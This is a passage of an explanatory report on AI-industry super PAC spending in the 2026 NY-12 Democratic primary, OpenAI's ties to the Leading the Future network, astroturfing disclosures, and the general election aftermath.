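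Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Lantern had no other known client. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaign Legal Center argued that the two companies were passing the money to other firms, and that the super PACs should have named those firms.

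The law is less clear than the complaint suggests. A political committee must name anyone to whom it pays more than $200 in a year, but it does not usually have to name its vendors' subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC allowed Walter Mondale's campaign to leave out a vendor's subcontractors where the vendor was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Lantern seems to fail at least the last of these conditions. The FEC has also penalised campaigns for using a vendor to hide a payment, including that of Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate who had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

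In 2022, though, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to report the firms its vendor paid only if the vendor was merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center was still challenging that dismissal in court when it filed against Think Big. Its evidence is also circumstantial, since it does not name any of the firms it believes did the work. Still, it is hard to believe that a new company with no public presence provided all those services itself.

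The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they complied with the law, according to the abstract of Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. Think Big's 10 June report still listed Lantern as the recipient of its payments. Campaign Legal Center later suggested, in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, that vendors might have wanted to avoid publicity or avoid upsetting politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. The article called on the FEC to enforce the law and reported no action by the agency.

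### The result

The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher led Bores by 39 per cent to 35 on the night of 23 June, with 85 per cent of the vote counted. In the full count, Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent) and Bores 37,637 (34.9 per cent), a difference of 4,303. Jack Schlossberg, who had led several of the early polls, came third with 10.9 per cent, and George Conway finished fifth with 6.1 per cent.

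Lasher, who won the primary, was not an ally of Leading the Future on policy. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* noted, supports a moratorium on building data centres. In one interview during the campaign, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

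Before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way," although his network was spending $13 million to defeat Lasher. On the policy, he was probably right.

Bores said in his concession statement that the "AI oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid but instead learned "how ready people are to push back". He put their spending at over $10 million, about $2 million more than the filings show.

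### What the spending did

Public polls are the best evidence on whether the attacks helped or hurt Bores, but they are not very good. All the firms in this table except Emerson are Democratic pollsters, which often work for campaigns or interest groups, and most of the samples were small.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Likely voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
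| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
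| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, with others |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Jobs and Democracy PAC made a similar claim on primary day. The attack got Bores national coverage, and WYSU concluded that the spending seemed mainly to have raised his profile.

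The polls support part of this argument. GQR's polls put Bores at 11 per cent around the start of March and 26 per cent in mid-May, before most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money arrived. But they also showed Lasher rising from 11 to 23 per cent, even though nobody was running a national campaign against him. Both men gained as Schlossberg lost support and undecided voters made up their minds. Hart Research found a much smaller rise for Bores, from 19 to 21 per cent, while Lasher went from 14 to 20.

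The timing also fits poorly with Calvin's version. Schoen Cooperman still had Bores at 9 per cent in early February, almost three months after the announcement and after both the first advertisement and the first ICE advertisement. This suggests that any backlash among voters was slow to start, but Public Policy Polling had him at 20 per cent later that month, so even that is uncertain.

The argument that the attack backfired is stronger for donors than for voters. Larsen said he entered the race as a direct result of threats against candidates who favoured regulation, and Carson's network existed to oppose Leading the Future. The $8 million attack helped bring Bores about $18.5 million in support, though some of that would probably have come anyway, because many people in AI safety already supported him. But the support also let Lasher and Schlossberg present Bores as the candidate of Anthropic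 and the cryptocurrency industry.

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. This is correct in the narrow sense that the network wanted Bores to lose and he did. Vlasto's response to the result was muted: he said the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network could equally have been embarrassed that the winner was another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

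Lasher also had many advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, who had represented the Upper West Side in Congress for more than three decades, endorsed his former aide, as did Governor Hochul and Bloomberg. Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and won it comfortably. A volunteer who spoke to Gothamist praised his pragmatism and knowledge of policy. Lasher also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly, while Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods. That could reflect the endorsements and Bloomberg's money, or it could mean that the attacks worked on older voters, who watch more television. The results by neighbourhood are not enough to separate the two effects.

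There is little sign that AI decided many votes. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but other issues mattered more to most people. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people across the country about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue, according to Rogelberg. New Yorkers may have cared more than the national figures suggest, since 84 per cent had supported the RAISE Act in a June 2025 poll. But a voter who wanted strict AI rules could choose either of the two leading candidates, so the result is very weak evidence of how popular regulation is.

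Adam Kovacevich, founder of the centre-left technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had failed. Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win, which is too strong, since Bores led or tied him in most polls.

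## OpenAI's links to the super PAC and the months after the primary

During the primary, Bores's supporters treated Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC, though OpenAI denied that it was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given the network $25 million. But much of the argument was about Chris Lehane, who took charge of OpenAI's policy work in August 2024 and is now its chief global affairs officer.

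### What Chris Lehane did

Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and later helped Airbnb fight local housing rules. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that he then set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that became Leading the Future's model. He also sits on the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that was a major Fairshake donor. Josh Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman, so he and Lehane had both worked on it before either turned to AI.

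In 2025, before the launch, Lehane held talks with Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quoted the Wall Street Journal as saying that Lehane was "involved in initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies. McCune openly presented the network as his firm's project. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that his firm wanted to use it to support politicians who understood the promise of AI.

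OpenAI has since confirmed that the network's organisers consulted Lehane while setting it up. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending, though only "in a very general way".

It is less clear how long Lehane kept advising the network. Early in 2026, Lapowsky cited a report in The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. By June, OpenAI was saying that he had no current involvement. Both could be true if he stopped in the spring, but then OpenAI's account, which mentions only the network's early days, omits some months of advice.

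Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* added that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help run the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Lehane and Vlasto's history at Fairshake makes it plausible, but an undenied rumour is weak evidence.

None of these accounts connects Lehane with the decision to target Bores. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt alone made all decisions about candidates. The case for Lehane's involvement rests on his past and on the campaign's style. He once said in a talk at Amherst College that people who attack you should have to "pay some type of price", and that you should expose who is behind them. The treatment of Bores resembles this approach, but Vlasto had also been through the Fairshake campaign, so he hardly needed Lehane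 to explain how it worked.

In December 2025, Lehane praised Governor Hochul for "harmoniz[ing]" the RAISE Act with California's law. This shows that he preferred the weaker version of Bores's bill, but not that he had any part in the campaign against Bores.

### OpenAI's statement and its critics

OpenAI set out its position in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* on 1 June 2026, three weeks before the primary. The company said it had given no money to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no PAC funded by its employees. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal. It said it did not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. The statement did not mention Lehane. The account of his early role came from a spokeswoman answering Transformer's questions.

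Federal filings record the $25 million given to the super PAC as gifts from Greg and Anna Brockman, which supports OpenAI's account of that money. The filings cannot establish who funded Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, because it does not have to name its donors.

Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, contradicted OpenAI's account. In a text message to Transformer on 3 May, he wrote that "four separate entities" were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked who did what, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran his group's funder, Leading the Future. Hunt responded that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with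 it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, his messages suggest that a senior figure in the network saw Brockman's gift as OpenAI's and thought it bought some influence, but they are not evidence that the company itself gave money. He may not have known how much influence it bought, since he said the funders talked to other people. The denial about Build American AI also doesn't rule out indirect funding, because the Brockmans' money could have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future if the super PAC pays for it.

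The Tech Oversight Project went further and accused OpenAI of "outright lies". It called the network Lehane's "brainchild" and argued that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's political strategist and launched by its president must be acting for the company. It also pointed out that the Brockmans had supplied about a third of the super PAC's $75 million. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, however, had given twice as much. The group offered no new evidence that the idea was Lehane's, and taking part in "initial conversations" is a much smaller role than conceiving the network.

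Both critics have a side in the wider dispute. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. Transformer has disclosed that its publisher received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

Transformer also reported that the network's policies had begun to follow OpenAI's. In the spring, OpenAI employees objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI suggested that this bill, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for a federal law. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism". Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. In 2025 the two organisations had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption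 of state AI laws.

This shift moved the network away from Andreessen Horowitz's position, since another group the firm backs, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both state bills. OpenAI's influence would explain the shift, as would a wish to please the Brockmans, who had promised a second $25 million but not yet paid it. Endorsing a bill that has already passed also concedes little.

The network also continued to pursue preemption. It spent about $259,000 supporting Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who released a draft bill in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the draft would override existing and future state laws on AI safety, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the House Speaker about it.

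### The anonymous accounts

By the time of the June statement, Lehane had started criticising the network in public. He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics", and told Wired that he wanted to let Leading the Future be "their own independent outside thing".

He may have been referring to any of several tactics. In May Wired had reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that the agency running the campaign said it answered directly to Vlasto. Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or roughly a dollar each.

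OpenAI said in its June statement that advocacy groups should not pass off paid campaigns as popular movements, a practice called astroturfing. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had exposed. One account, JonathanDoomer, posed as an AI critic and posted pro-China opinions and memes promoting violence to stop the technology. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

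The Tech Oversight Project reported that some of the posts used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It also said that almost everyone spreading the material was affiliated with the network, and it counted Vlasto and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, among those affiliates. If the report is right about Kwon, an OpenAI executive was helping to spread the kind of material his company had just condemned, though he may not have known who wrote it.

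### The second $25 million

OpenAI's employees had pushed for the June statement. One of them told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon previewed the statement for employees on 1 June. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the network. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show congressional aides a company document criticising the network's tactics.

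In July, a group of employees said they would pool over $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which had bought advertisements for Bores in the last days of the primary.

By then Brockman had told staff that he was not planning another gift. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February the group told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June.

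Around 11 June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the Times reported the message only on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Voters in NY-12 therefore did not know when they voted that one of the network's main sources of money had no plans to give more.

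Guardrails Alliance attributed the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Lovely's title credits employees. Brockman's message supports these accounts, because he cited the effect on his colleagues as his reason. He did not tell his colleagues that the attack on Bores had been a mistake, though he had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the network's spending.

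The money was already late at the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane, so either the pressure began earlier or something else caused the first delay. The phrase "at this time" leaves Brockman free to give again.

The missing gift could also explain $25 million of the gap between the amount the network said it raised in 2025 and its federal filings, if that amount included pledges.

### The general election

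Even without the money, the network finished the year's elections with just over $20 million in the bank, so a shortage of funds does not explain why it did so little in the autumn. By 26 October it had spent $27.4 million on primaries, nearly a third of it on attacking Bores, and only $7.4 million on the general election.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and Public First had together put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on the fight over Bores. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on political money, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sledge suggested that NY-12 might be the race that forced the industry to keep a lower profile. The timing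 fits, but anger about data centres was also growing, and would have made the networks cautious even if Bores had never run.

Leading the Future's general election total reached about $10 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's reporting that most of it went to safe seats. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. If the $10 million includes all of that money, nearly half of the network's general election spending went to supporting Graham.

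Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overstated its own success. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including candidates Public First had supported. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these Republicans might have lost whoever paid for their advertising. Altman had been more pessimistic than either network in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

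AI and cryptocurrency super PACs look more successful when judged by races won than by money spent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the candidates they backed in safe races all won, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. A super PAC can increase its number of wins, and earn some goodwill, by spending modest sums on candidates who are almost certain to be elected.

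Leading the Future made many payments that fit this pattern. It spent $289,000 supporting Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from Brooklyn, and $333,000 supporting Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, neither of whom was in much danger in November. A simple count gives Clarke's success the same weight as Bores's defeat, which cost the network 28 times as much. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so such a count can obscure a handful of expensive races among dozens of cheap ones.

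The results of the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, which are separate from those of the AI groups, show how much a win rate can depend on the choice of races. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White counted 74 wins in the 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 in the 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent. (Her counts total 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from Fairshake's.) Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it backing losing candidates.

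### Bores after the primary

In early June, before the primary, both houses of the New York legislature unanimously passed another of Bores's AI bills. The bill, which he sponsored with State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, covers children's use of chatbots. It would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or eating disorders in minors, simulating human relationships with them, or urging them to keep conversations secret. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill then went to Governor Hochul, and the Tech Oversight Project urged her to sign it without changes like those she had made to the RAISE Act.

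On 15 September Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had already raised $10 million, more than Leading the Future had spent on defeating him, and planned to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores said in an interview (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*) that he was not trying to outspend Leading the Future, though he wished he could. Who Decides would work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states.

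He hoped that groups Democrats already trusted would develop their own AI policies and agree on "a shared floor of an agenda". His model was the coalition that had supported the RAISE Act, made up of 55 organisations with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. He argued that most voters know what they think about Medicare, but that with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

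He again described the other side loosely, as a small part of Silicon Valley that wanted no regulation of AI at all. He also said that 80 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation. Gioino paired this claim with an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

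Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch with him since the primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The resignation had increased interest in AI safety in Washington. All of these politicians were Democrats, though Bores said he would talk to anyone.
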